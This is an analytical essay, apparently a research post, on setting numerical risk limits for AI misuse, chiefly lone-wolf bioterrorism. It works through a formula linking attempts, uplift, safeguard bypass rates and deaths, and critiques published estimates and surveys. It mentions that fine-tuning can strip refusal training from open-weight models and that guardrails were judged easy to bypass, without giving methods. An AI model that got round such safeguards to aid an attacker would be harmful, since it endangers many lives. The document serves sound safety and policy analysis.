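Even with a frequency added, determining L would require an assumption about D. Suppose a regulator allowed incidents with more than 50 deaths once in 1,000 years. That would allow 0.06 expected deaths a year if a typical incident killed 60 people, but 10 if a typical incident killed 10,000.

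The definitions also imply odd exchange rates between lives and money. Equating a billion dollars with 50 people values each person at $20 million, and equating "hundreds of billions" with "thousands" gives more like $100 million each. By comparison, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001. Probably nobody meant these figures as exchange rates. The rates matter most for cyberattacks, where much of the harm is financial, and one published calculation uses the billion-dollar figure as its reference point.

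### Added risk, and what it is added to

L in the formula limits added deaths rather than total deaths, because a developer could not meet a limit on the total. If ten people a year attempt an attack and each has a 1% chance of succeeding unaided, with 10,000 deaths per success, the baseline risk is 1,000 expected deaths a year. Every AI system would fail a limit of 10 total deaths a year, even one that gave attackers no help, and withdrawing the system would not bring the total below 1,000.

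Estimates of added risk can vary widely with the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. Suppose a company releases a model every year, and each adds 10 expected deaths a year compared with a world that has only the previous one. Every release stays within a limit of 10, but after ten releases the models together add 100 expected deaths a year compared with a world without them. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which risk across the industry rises without anyone detecting it.

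Comparing with competitors' models causes a similar problem. If two companies offer the same model without safeguards, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would save nobody, since attackers would use the other one. Yet with the invented values, the two together add 5,000 deaths a year. Raman and colleagues call such comparisons a slippery slope and reject the idea that existing unmitigated risks excuse new ones.

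The comparison still has some merit. Safeguards also block legitimate researchers, and if the same answer is a search away, blocking it hinders them for no benefit. The comparison seems right for a company deciding whether to block one particular kind of answer, but it works badly as a basis for L because every company can rely on it at once. A fixed baseline, such as a world without advanced AI, avoids the drift. But that baseline gets harder to estimate each year, as fewer attackers work without AI and analysts have to guess how those who use it would have managed otherwise.

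### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run it on their own computers. The developer cannot then monitor users, close accounts or withdraw the model. Users can also remove its refusal training by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose.

For such a model, b is close to 1, so the formula limits uplift directly. With the invented values, u can be at most L / (M × D) = 10 / (10 × 10,000), or 1 in 10,000, which is 500 times lower than the uplift of 0.05 assumed so far. A developer who wants to publish a model's weights cannot count on safeguards, so it has to show that the model would barely help an attacker. Raman and colleagues suggest a margin for this reason, for example a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. For some thresholds, they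 would also ignore safeguards on every kind of model, because in early 2025 they considered virtually all guardrails easy to get around. Under those thresholds, b would be 1 for every model, and there would be no jailbreak-resistance target to set.

A downloadable model also changes the calculation for developers of closed models. Suppose one gives attackers an uplift of 0.025, half the 0.05 that the best closed models give. It adds 2,500 expected deaths a year. If developers of closed models include the downloadable model in their baseline, their own added uplift falls to 0.025 and their b(max) rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250. By this calculation, they can relax their safeguards even though the world has become more dangerous.

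Experts disagree about whether downloadable models need separate thresholds. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, respondents from the private sector leaned against the idea (−0.42) and everyone else leaned towards it (0.52). The formula suggests that the limit on deaths can stay the same, since a death counts equally whichever model contributed to it, but the test has to differ because a developer can hardly improve b after publishing the weights.

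### Dividing the limit

Suppose the public would accept 10 added deaths a year from AI as a whole, and ten developers each adopt L = 10. If the ten yearly attempts are spread evenly, each developer faces one a year and calculates a b(max) of 10 / (1 × 0.05 × 10,000), or 1 in 50. If every developer is exactly at that maximum, each meets its own limit, but the total is 100 deaths a year, ten times the intended risk.

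Giving each developer a tenth of the limit, one death a year, lowers b(max) to 1 in 500, but this is enough only if each attacker sticks to one model. An attacker who tries all ten, with an independent 1 in 500 chance at each, has a probability of 1 − 0.998^10, or about 2%, of getting through at least one. Ten such attackers a year would bring the total back to about 99 deaths. To keep it near 10, each developer would need a bypass probability of about 1 in 5,000. Developers reach that figure if they count everyone who tries their model, including people who also try other models, rather than only their share of the market.

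Equal shares may be unfair. A company with half of all users might attract half of the attackers, so it would need far better safeguards than a small rival to stay within the same allowance. Shares in proportion to users would fix that, but they would allow the largest company to create the most risk and leave a newcomer with almost no allowance. Either way, someone has to keep track of the total and adjust the shares when another developer enters. There is currently no common minimum, and Anterola and colleagues warn that companies' differing thresholds could lead to a race to the bottom in safety.

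A limit per model is worse than a limit per company, since a company with five models would get five allowances and could get a sixth by releasing a slightly different version. HSE closed a similar loophole by treating all of a company's chemical units at one location as a single activity.

The limit also has to cover every route to mass harm. If a developer allots all 10 deaths to biological weapons, nothing is left for chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Raman and colleagues, following Koessler and colleagues, give the general rule that the fewer harms and scenarios an analysis covers, and the shorter the period, the stricter its threshold should be. For instance, if biological weapons get half of the limit, b(max) for biological attacks falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. An equal split between routes would be simple but probably wasteful. If a developer can easily block one route almost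 completely, it makes sense to do so and leave most of the allowance to routes that are harder to block.

Expected deaths can be added up, but other harms are harder to combine. Ziosi and colleagues found no settled method for adding a model's risks together. It is unclear, for example, whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model that is otherwise very safe. Some established industries allow a worse result on one risk if another improves by at least as much. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed wanted different thresholds for different types of harm (1.22) and tended to oppose a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67).

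### Should the number decide?

A developer that estimates a new model would exceed its share of L could hold the model back on that basis alone, or weigh the estimate alongside other evidence. Koessler and colleagues favoured weighing it alongside other evidence, at least until estimates improve. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for release decisions. The surveyed experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform releases (average score 1.22) and that a developer who exceeds one should examine the system further (1.49). Their average score for a strict rule against release when a threshold is exceeded was exactly zero.

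One argument for a binding number is consistency. Without a common measure, a company might spend heavily on a risk expected to kill one person a year and neglect another expected to kill fifty. A number also guards against motivated reasoning. By the time the safety tests come back, a company has already spent a lot on the model, so its staff have a strong incentive to judge a disappointing result acceptable. If they set L beforehand, they have to argue openly for changing it. Capability thresholds give some of the same protection, but "meaningful uplift" is easier to reinterpret after seeing the results than 10 deaths a year.

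Most of the opposition comes from the poor quality of the estimates. One participant in a public consultation held alongside the survey complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Even a developer who makes an honest estimate has to decide what counts as passing. Suppose the limit is 10 added deaths a year, and the mean estimate is 6, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 20. Of the two tests that Raman and colleagues describe, the model would pass the one that uses the mean but fail the one that uses the upper end of the interval. The EU's code of practice requires a safety margin for such uncertainty, but Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave it out.

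This objection is less decisive than it looks, because capability thresholds depend on the same unknowns. Anyone who decides that a certain level of skill in biology is too dangerous has guessed how many people would misuse it and how many would die. Raman and colleagues similarly write that capability evaluations encode risk tolerances implicitly. An explicit estimate may be just as wrong, but outsiders can see which input they disagree with.

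A binding limit also gives developers a reason to report low numbers. The formula multiplies four uncertain quantities, so a company that halves its estimate of each one lowers the result by a factor of 16, and each estimate could still look reasonable. The experts worried about companies downplaying risks (1.44) and about conflicts of interest (1.54). Of the 98 statements in the survey, they agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

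L also does not account for a model's benefits. A model that adds 12 deaths a year but helps doctors save a thousand people would fail a limit of 10, while a useless model that adds 9 would pass. Raman and colleagues argue that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, but they want regulators to give guidance on weighing risks against benefits below that level. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to quantify. HSE's three bands are a reasonable compromise because they combine an upper limit with cost-benefit analysis below it. The surveyed experts supported each part of that scheme for AI: a level above which risks are unacceptable (1.25), a level below which no further measures are necessary (0.91), and between them a duty to reduce risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90).

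The remaining dispute is over who may choose the limit. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) observes that prominent AI companies have largely defined the thresholds themselves. In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The experts surveyed disagreed most with the statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43), and they also disagreed with leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, researchers and the people affected (1.08). Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice.

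There is a strong case against letting companies choose the limit, because most of the people an engineered pandemic would kill are neither customers nor shareholders of the company that took the risk. Leaving the choice to national regulators raises a similar problem, since many of those people would be citizens of other countries. If ten countries each allowed their own companies the full limit, the total risk could reach ten times the limit, just as it could if ten developers each used the full limit.

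## Estimating how many people would attempt an attack

The number of attempts a year, M, is the input that a developer is least able to measure. A developer can test what its model knows about biology and hire people to attack its safeguards, but it cannot run an experiment to find out how many people would try to start an epidemic. Historical data is of limited help because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, the rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in modern times is effectively zero. Bioterrorism analysts therefore rely largely on expert judgement, whereas cybercrime analysts can correct their estimates using reports of real breaches.

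### Four ways to count attackers

Experts who agreed on every fact could still disagree about the "number of attackers", because the phrase can mean at least four things:

- the people who could carry out an attack, whether or not they would ever want to
- the people who want to, whether or not they could
- the people who try in a given year
- the people who try in a given year and are able to succeed.

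A virologist who doesn't want to hurt anyone belongs only to the first group. Someone who writes online that humanity deserves a plague may belong to the second. If that person then spends three months in a garage trying and failing to cause one, they also belong to the third.

M is the third count. It includes hopeless attempts that last for weeks or more, because the formula deals with the chance of success separately, through the uplift u. Using the fourth count for M would account for the difficulty of an attack twice.

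The gap between the first two counts is the main reason to worry about AI here. *Dark Speculation* (2025) summarises an argument by the writer Holden Karnofsky that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. AI could teach the people who want to use one how to make it. If so, the number of people who can make such a weapon today is a poor guide to how many dangerous attempts there would be with AI's help.

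Estimates of how many attacks people attempt depend on what counts as an attempt. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites a figure of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, when perhaps 3,000 people were carrying out such attacks. That would be about 160,000 attempts each, so the figure probably counts every scam email or automated scan. Counting only serious attempts to break in, the paper estimates about 35 per person, over 4,000 times fewer.

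### Righetti's estimate

The most detailed public estimate for biology is by Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI. It covers only attacks in which a "lone wolf" makes a virus and releases it to start an epidemic. A lone wolf here is an individual or a group of up to five people who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation, and an epidemic is an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. The estimate excludes chemical weapons, larger groups and diseases that do not spread between people, so a developer's M would have to be larger.

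Righetti multiplies six quantities, four of which vary between three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory ("wet-lab") biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could afford the equipment. Where two figures appear below, the second is for a future in which AI systems coach people through the laboratory work and planning.

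| Input | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3, then 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

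The other two inputs are the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, which Righetti estimates at 20%, and the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million.

On these figures, about 89,000 people could make and release such a virus today, with a 90% range from 23,000 to 405,000. With AI help, the number rises to 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million). AI help also raises the annual chance of a lone-wolf epidemic from 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%), which accounts for the increase in expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

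With AI help, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people come from groups whose members rarely attempt an attack. PhDs would make about three quarters of the capable attempts today, but only about a fifth once AI help is available.

The group sizes are among the firmer inputs. For PhDs, Righetti started with about 2,600 relevant doctorates a year in the United States and multiplied by 16 years, a figure that allows for smaller classes in the past and outdated skills. About 60% of these people could afford the equipment, and the world has about 3.5 times as many of them as the United States. That gives roughly 90,000, which Righetti raised to 150,000 after looking at private sources. One reviewer saw no reason to leave out people over 65, and another asked why an attacker could not take out a loan. Such changes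 might move the total by about a factor of two, while Righetti's 90% range for how often PhDs attempt an attack spans a factor of a hundred, from 0.03 to 3 per million.

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the estimate. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on it and paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400. Their median estimates, a 0.1% yearly chance of an epidemic today and 0.6% with AI help, were similar to his or somewhat lower. The median expert thought AI would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000.

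This agreement is weaker support than it seems. The reviewers may have anchored on Righetti's reasoning and numbers, which they read before giving their own. They also differed widely from one another, which the medians don't show. For several inputs, one reviewer's 5th-to-95th percentile range did not overlap with another's. The superforecasters' estimate of the rate at which STEM graduates would attempt an attack was about three times Righetti's. Four reviewers suggested that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalised, and two argued the opposite.

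### Five attempts a year, or 0.06

Righetti does not publish a figure for M, but it can be calculated from the inputs. The table below uses the rates at which people would try with AI help. It calculates the share who are capable by multiplying the laboratory figure by the figure for practical obstacles. For the two less skilled groups, the practical obstacles figure is the 26% given in the main text.

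| Group | Attempts a year | Share who are capable | Capable attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab biology PhDs | 150,000 × 0.3 per million = 0.045 | 40% × 67% = 27% | 0.012 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million × 0.06 per million = 1.2 | 11% × 26% = 2.9% | 0.034 |
| Others | 200 million × 0.02 per million = 4 | 1% × 26% = 0.26% | 0.010 |
| Total | 5.2 | | 0.057 |

The same study therefore implies about five attempts a year if anyone's attempt counts, or about 0.06 if only attempts by people able to succeed count. A developer who used 0.06 as M, and then multiplied it by an uplift that already reflects how hard an attack is, would conclude that safeguards about 90 times too weak were adequate.

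It seems more consistent to multiply the rates by the whole population of STEM graduates, because Righetti derived several of them by dividing past cases by that population, most of whom could not make a virus. However, Righetti defines the rate of trying for people who could succeed, and notes that someone who expects to fail is less likely to try. If so, the estimate of five a year is too high.

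Four of the five attempts come from the "others", the group with the least evidence behind its rate. Righetti's range for them today is 0.003 to 0.3 per million, which would mean 0.6 to 60 attempts a year. One reviewer thought it extremely unlikely that anyone without a STEM background would make a meaningful attempt. Another did not believe that such people were 30 times less likely to try than PhDs.

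The length of an attempt matters too. Righetti counts anyone who puts in at least a month of serious effort, but expects most of them to give up soon afterwards:

| Effort of at least | Share of attempts | Attempts a year, from the total of 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | 5.2 |
| 3 months | 32% | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 16% | 0.8 |
| 12 months | 8% | 0.4 |
| 24 months | 4% | 0.2 |

These shares come from past bomb plots and biological crimes, studies of how lone terrorists prepare, and a survey, with a rough check against how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. From the survey answers, Righetti calculated that people who kept going for at least six months would account for 85% of the successes by unaided STEM graduates. If a model shortened the work to a few weeks, many attempts that people now abandon out of boredom would become serious.

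Some of Righetti's figures are inconsistent. Righetti labels the row for practical obstacles as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed. The second meaning must be right, because Righetti says that PhDs would do better at this stage and calls the same numbers a success rate in a later table. For the two less skilled groups, the figure is 33% in the summary, 26% in the main text's tables, and 50% in a sentence beside one of those tables. The laboratory figure for "others" today is 0.1% in some tables and 0.05% in another.

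None of this matters much. Replacing 26% with 33% gives a total of 0.069 capable attempts a year, and replacing it with 50% gives 0.098. (Multiplying the inputs by hand also gives slightly different totals from the published ones, which come from simulations that draw each input from its range.) The errors in the rate of trying are more serious.

### Where the rate of trying comes from

Righetti estimated the rate in four ways, and the results lie far apart.

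A database of attempts to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons lists 13 relevant cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. About half of those whose education is known had a degree. If that holds for all 13, there were 6.5 cases among 21 million graduates over 30 years, or about 0.01 per million a year. Rose Hadshar reviewed past cases to see who would have chosen an epidemic weapon if it had been feasible. She found one strong case and six possible ones, equivalent to about 2.5 cases in half a century, or 0.002 per million a year. The strong case was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Righetti elsewhere cites the cult as an example of a group too large to count as a lone wolf.

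**Other violence.** Righetti compared epidemic terrorism with crimes that might reflect a similar state of mind. Since 1970, about one airline pilot in 3 million a year has deliberately crashed a plane or tried to. The United States has about one mass shooting per 12 million adults a year, or one per 66 million counting only those in public places. Righetti guessed that epidemic terrorism is at least ten times rarer than any of these, and considered plots to assassinate the US president the closest match.

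Those 32 plots occurred over nearly 80 years among an average of about 175 million adults, or 32 per 14 billion person-years. The appendix correctly gives this rate as one per 400 million person-years, which is about 0.0025 per million. The main text instead gives 32 per 400 million, or about 0.1 per million, which is some 40 times too high.

**Extremist beliefs.** This method starts with the number of people who hold views that could justify an epidemic, such as hatred of humanity or a wish for the apocalypse. Righetti compared the size of online forums for such views with that of forums for mainstream politics, and estimated that about 450,000 Americans hold them. Polls on other causes suggest that 2% to 8% of believers support an extreme version. Records of jihadist, far-right and environmental offences suggest that between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 600,000 of these extreme supporters act on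 their views in a given year. Righetti guessed that 10% to 50% of these attempts would involve a pandemic. The median result is 0.1 attempts a year in the United States, or 0.0005 per million people. Righetti regards this as an underestimate, because many killers have no worked-out ideology.

The fourth source is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The central estimates were that about 1 in 100,000 PhDs and 1 in 10 million non-experts would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to make an epidemic weapon. Two respondents answered 1 in 1,000, which would mean 150 attempts a year even in the smallest group. Righetti suspected that some respondents had misread the question, and therefore treated the survey's estimates as an upper limit.

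The next table converts each result to attempts a year among the 20 million STEM graduates, without AI help.

| Method | Rate per million a year | Attempts a year among STEM graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Past plots, from the weapons database | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Past plots, as judged by Hadshar | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Assassination plots, as in the main text | 0.1 | 2 |
| Assassination plots, as in the appendix | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
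| Extremist beliefs | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Survey, non-experts | 0.1 | 2 |
| Righetti's overall guess in the appendix | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Rate used in Righetti's model | 0.03 | 0.6 |

The figures range from one attempt a century to two a year, a factor of 200. The model's rate, 0.03 per million people per year, is 30 times higher than Righetti's overall guess in the appendix, which is one person in a billion per year. The 0.03 may come from taking the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the main text's figures for past plots (0.01) and assassination plots (0.1). If so, correcting the assassination figure would lower the rate to about 0.005.

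Across all three groups, the model's rates without AI help give about 2.6 attempts a year. The belief-based rate would give about 0.1, and the survey's answers would give more than 20 if people without STEM degrees tried as often as those with them.

It is hard to say which method to trust most. Only the survey's respondents were asked directly about the right quantity, but they had no more data than anyone else. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers some evidence about whose guesses to prefer. It found that superforecasters did better than specialists in biosecurity and virology at predicting the results of a trial in which people used AI for laboratory work. But predicting how a novice will do in a laboratory is quite different from predicting how many people want to kill thousands of strangers.

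### Plots that nobody recorded

Every method based on past cases misses plots that left no public trace. Police may keep a case quiet, and US state and local police have no general duty to report ideologically motivated plots they stop. Someone who loses interest after six weeks may never be noticed. In the weapons database Righetti used, only 3 of the 48 biological cases are early-stage plots, which seems too few if most people give up early.

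Righetti's example is the poison ricin. About eight incidents are on public record in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts he spoke to felt strongly that more than 10 people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the recorded rate. With about 250 million American adults, 0.3 a year is 0.001 per million adults and 10 a year is 0.04. These happen to be close to the two rates Righetti gives for epidemic terrorism, 0.001 in the appendix and 0.03 in the model, so believing that most cases go unrecorded could by itself explain the gap between them.

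The experts' figure is only an impression, and they may have included attempts that involved less than a month of sustained effort. Ricin plots are also a poor guide to the number of attempts with epidemic weapons, because ricin does not spread from person to person and may appeal to someone who wants to kill one particular enemy. Still, the public database clearly errs toward undercounting, since it can hardly contain more plots than there were.

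The missing cases also matter more for M than they would for a history of terrorism. A historian could reasonably leave out people who gave up because the work was too difficult, since they harmed nobody, but a capable model might help such people succeed. Intelligence agencies may have better data, which AI companies usually cannot access, and Righetti suggests that the agencies have more options for narrowing the range.

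Past rates can also mislead because terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. An average over 30 quiet years would have been too low for the decade that followed. AI or news coverage of an attack could start another wave.

### Counting mass killers instead

A much simpler approach is to use the number of people who already commit mass violence. Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, estimate the expected casualties from one attacker who follows a model's instructions and multiply them by a yearly "rate of occurrence" of 30. They describe this rate as the number of mass murders in 2017, based on FBI data for the United States.

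One study tested a small open model with reduced safeguards. It estimated that the model's instructions for one chemical weapon had a 0.82% chance of working, and past attacks with that weapon had caused an average of about 2,315 casualties, including injuries. This comes to about 19 expected casualties per attempt, or about 568 a year at 30 attempts a year. In the formula, M is 30 and b is 1.

The figure of 30 matches the FBI's count of "active shooter" incidents in 2017, in which someone was killing or trying to kill people in a populated area. It is not a count of mass murders, because a shooting can qualify even if nobody is hurt, as The Trace notes. Time reported that the FBI counted only 20 mass killings, with three or more deaths, in 2016 and 2017 combined. The 30 active-shooter incidents in 2017 were also the most since the FBI's records began in 2000, up from 20 in 2016. Replacing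 30 with the average of about 10 mass killings a year would lower the casualty figure from 568 to about 190.

A larger problem is the assumption that all these attackers would switch to a chemical or biological weapon. Thirty attackers a year among 250 million American adults is 0.12 per million. That is 4 times the rate in Righetti's model for STEM graduates, 12 times the rate for "others" and 120 times the overall guess in the appendix. The comparison is loose because Righetti counts only epidemic weapons, and some people who would never start an epidemic might use a poison.

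Kim and Potluri say that their scores are order-of-magnitude estimates. The choice of 30 doesn't affect which of two models is rated more dangerous, but it greatly affects the limit set on b. The calculation would be easier to defend if it included the share of mass killers who would switch. If 1 in 100 would, M from this source would be 0.3 a year rather than 30. Nobody has measured that share, but including it would at least make the assumption explicit.

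### How rare is the motive?

Mass killers might be counted as would-be users of such weapons because they have already shown the rarest part of the motive, a willingness to kill strangers indiscriminately. They may use guns only because guns are easy to get and use. In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that there may be many "malicious (but otherwise average) people" and that, given an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it. On this view, the lack of attacks so far reflects their difficulty and is weak evidence about how many people would try if attacks became easy.

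Righetti gives several reasons to take this seriously. Some doomsday cults, radical environmentalists and people who think it wrong to have children might favour an epidemic for ideological reasons, and some have written online that they would welcome one. Lone attackers have fewer allies whom a disease might kill, so they may worry less about where it spreads. The novelty of such an attack could also attract someone who wants to shock the world.

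The opposing case is that wanting to kill people in a crowd is very different from wanting to kill people everywhere. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and a bomb or an assassination may serve that better than a disease that could kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, and Covid-19 does not seem to have made either group more interested in biological weapons. Lone attackers also tend to choose simple plots. Transformer describes the average American mass shooter as a white man in his mid-30s who acts alone and has no particular expertise, and asks whether he would use a biological weapon instead of bullets if he could. He can use a gun on the day he decides to act, but even with AI assistance, a biological weapon would probably require weeks of careful work, during which he might change his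 mind.

David Manheim, who founded a research group on existential risk, told Transformer that there is so little terrorism because most people do not want to do it and are busy with other things. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar point about people with relevant skills. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

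This is good evidence that biologists very rarely want to commit mass murder, but it is not enough to estimate the rate precisely. If PhDs attempted attacks at the top of Righetti's range, 3 per million a year, a group of 150,000 would have made about 11 attempts in 25 years. Only about 13% of those who tried could both make a virus and overcome the practical obstacles, so we would expect about 1.5 capable attempts. If attempts are independent, there would still be about a 22% chance of seeing none. 25 years without such an attack is therefore compatible with a rate ten times higher or ten times lower than Righetti's central estimate.

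The record is even less informative about people without the skills, because it cannot separate those who never wanted to attack from those who wanted to but saw no way of doing it. Lack of motive and lack of skill can both explain the absence of attacks, but they lead to different predictions for M when a model removes the technical barrier. If few people have the motive, M will stay low even when the work becomes easy. If difficulty has been holding people back, M will rise with u, and a count of past attempts will underestimate M for the models where a developer needs the estimate.

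## Working back to a required bypass probability

A developer can solve for b(max) without estimating M, u and D separately, because the formula uses only their product, which is the expected deaths a year that AI would add if every attacker had its unrestricted help. Righetti's results contain an estimate of this product for epidemics started by lone wolves, though he did not calculate a bypass probability. He estimates that AI help without safeguards would raise expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 2,000 would happen anyway, so safeguards can prevent at most 12,000.

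If a fraction b of attackers gets the help and the rest gain nothing, AI adds 12,000 × b deaths a year. Setting this equal to the limit L gives b(max) = L / 12,000.

| Limit L (added deaths a year) | b(max) | Attackers who may get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | 1 in 12 |
| 100 | 0.8% | 1 in 120 |
| 10 | 0.08% | 1 in 1,200 |

Righetti's inputs imply about five attempts a year. At that rate, a bypass probability of 1 in 120 means about one bypass every 23 years. Most of the people who bypassed the safeguards would still fail to cause an epidemic.

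The figure of 12,000 covers AI systems in general rather than one company's model, so b is the chance that an attacker gets the help from at least one of them. L is the part of the overall limit set aside for this kind of attack.

The target also depends on what the models can do. Righetti defines how much the models help through two hypothetical trials. In one, access to AI raises the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points. In the other, STEM graduates with AI write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Righetti estimates that there would be 52,000 deaths a year if AI could also help people discover dangerous viruses. Safeguards could then prevent 50,000 of these deaths, and the target for L = 100 would tighten to 1 in 500.

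### Why the study's own inputs give twice as many deaths

L is an average number of deaths per year, so it should be divided by an average too. The 12,000 does not appear to be one. Anyone who multiplies the study's central inputs by hand gets about twice as many deaths:

| Result | Inputs multiplied by hand | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, without AI help | 0.16% | 0.15% |
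| Chance of an epidemic per year, with AI help | 1.14% | 1.05% |
| Deaths a year, without AI help | 4,100 | 2,000 |
| Deaths a year, with AI help | 28,400 | 14,000 |
| Added deaths a year | 24,300 | 12,000 |

For example, the inputs imply 0.057 capable attempts a year with AI help. Multiplying by the 20% chance that a released virus causes an epidemic gives a 1.14% chance of an epidemic each year, and multiplying that by 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives 28,400 expected deaths a year.

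The two columns have nearly the same epidemic frequency and differ mainly in deaths, so the gap must come from D. Dividing 14,000 by 1.05% gives about 1.3 million deaths per epidemic, about half the 2.5 million listed in the inputs. Righetti's 90% range for D is 100,000 to 10 million. If D follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with that range, its median is 1 million, but a few enormous epidemics pull its mean up to about 2.7 million. The 2.5 million in the inputs is therefore close to a mean.

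Righetti's published results are medians. His charts mark the 50th percentile of his simulations as the central value, although in the text he calls the same figures expected deaths, which would be means. The two can differ greatly. If an epidemic were equally likely to kill 100,000, 1 million or 10 million people, the median would be 1 million but the mean would be 3.7 million.

With 24,000 added deaths, the target for L = 100 halves to about 0.4%, or 1 in 240. Using the summary's figure of 33% for overcoming practical obstacles, instead of 26%, raises the added deaths to about 30,000 and lowers the target to 0.3%. Even these targets may be too lenient, since some of the other inputs also look like medians.

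D is uncertain too. Nobody has deliberately started an epidemic on this scale, so Righetti relied on studies of natural ones. Most of his sources implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but much of that average came from a small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people. Without such extreme cases, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Raising D from 0.4 million to 4.5 million, with everything else fixed, lowers the target for L = 100 from 2.6% to 0.2%.

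Righetti's reviewers would have set looser targets. Their median estimate rose from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year, and the median among the six subject-matter experts in the group rose only from 5,000 to 7,000.

| Source of the estimate | Added deaths a year | b(max) for L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-matter experts' medians | 2,000 | 5% |
| All reviewers' medians | 6,000 | 1.7% |
| Published results | 12,000 | 0.8% |
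| Inputs multiplied by hand | 24,000 | 0.4% |
| The same, with 33% for practical obstacles | 30,000 | 0.3% |
| Published results, with help in discovering viruses | 50,000 | 0.2% |

The estimates of added deaths differ by a factor of 25, and so do the targets. The reviewers' figures are medians, so the average harm they had in mind was probably higher, and the targets in the first two rows are probably too lenient.

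### Which attackers get through

The inputs imply that some bypasses are more dangerous than others, which a single b does not capture. The next table shows how many expected deaths AI help would add per attempt, using the rates at which people would try with that help.

| Group | Attempts a year | Uplift u, in percentage points | Added deaths per attempt | Added deaths a year if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
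| Wet-lab biology PhDs | 0.045 | 2.7 | 67,000 | 3,000 |
| STEM graduates | 1.2 | 0.52 | 13,000 | 15,600 |
| Others | 4 | 0.047 | 1,200 | 4,700 |
| Total | 5.2 | | | 23,300 |

For STEM graduates, the share of attempts made by people who can make and release a virus rises from 0.26% to 2.86%, an increase of 2.6 percentage points. One release in five causes an epidemic, so u is 0.52 percentage points. Multiplying u by 2.5 million deaths gives 13,000 additional expected deaths per attempt.

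A bypass by a biology PhD is therefore more than 50 times as harmful as one by someone without a STEM degree. If 5% of the PhDs bypassed the safeguards, they would add about 150 deaths a year and exceed a limit of 100 even if the safeguards stopped everyone else. This could realistically happen because a biologist's questions look more like ordinary research. The difference in harm could be even larger, since one reviewer expected molecular biology PhDs to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as STEM graduates. However, most of the added risk still comes from STEM graduates because PhDs make so few attempts.

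The total is about 1,000 short of the 24,300 calculated earlier. The missing deaths come from people who try only because AI exists. Righetti doubled the rate of trying for the two less skilled groups, reasoning that more people might attempt an attack if they knew AI had raised their chances. A few of these newcomers would succeed even without the model's help. If they all still tried after the safeguards blocked them, AI would add about 1,000 deaths a year even with b at zero, and no safeguard could meet a limit of 100. Dividing L by 12,000 avoids this problem only by assuming that people who cannot get the help do not try. That seems plausible if it is widely known that the safeguards work, but less so if would-be attackers believe they can get past them.

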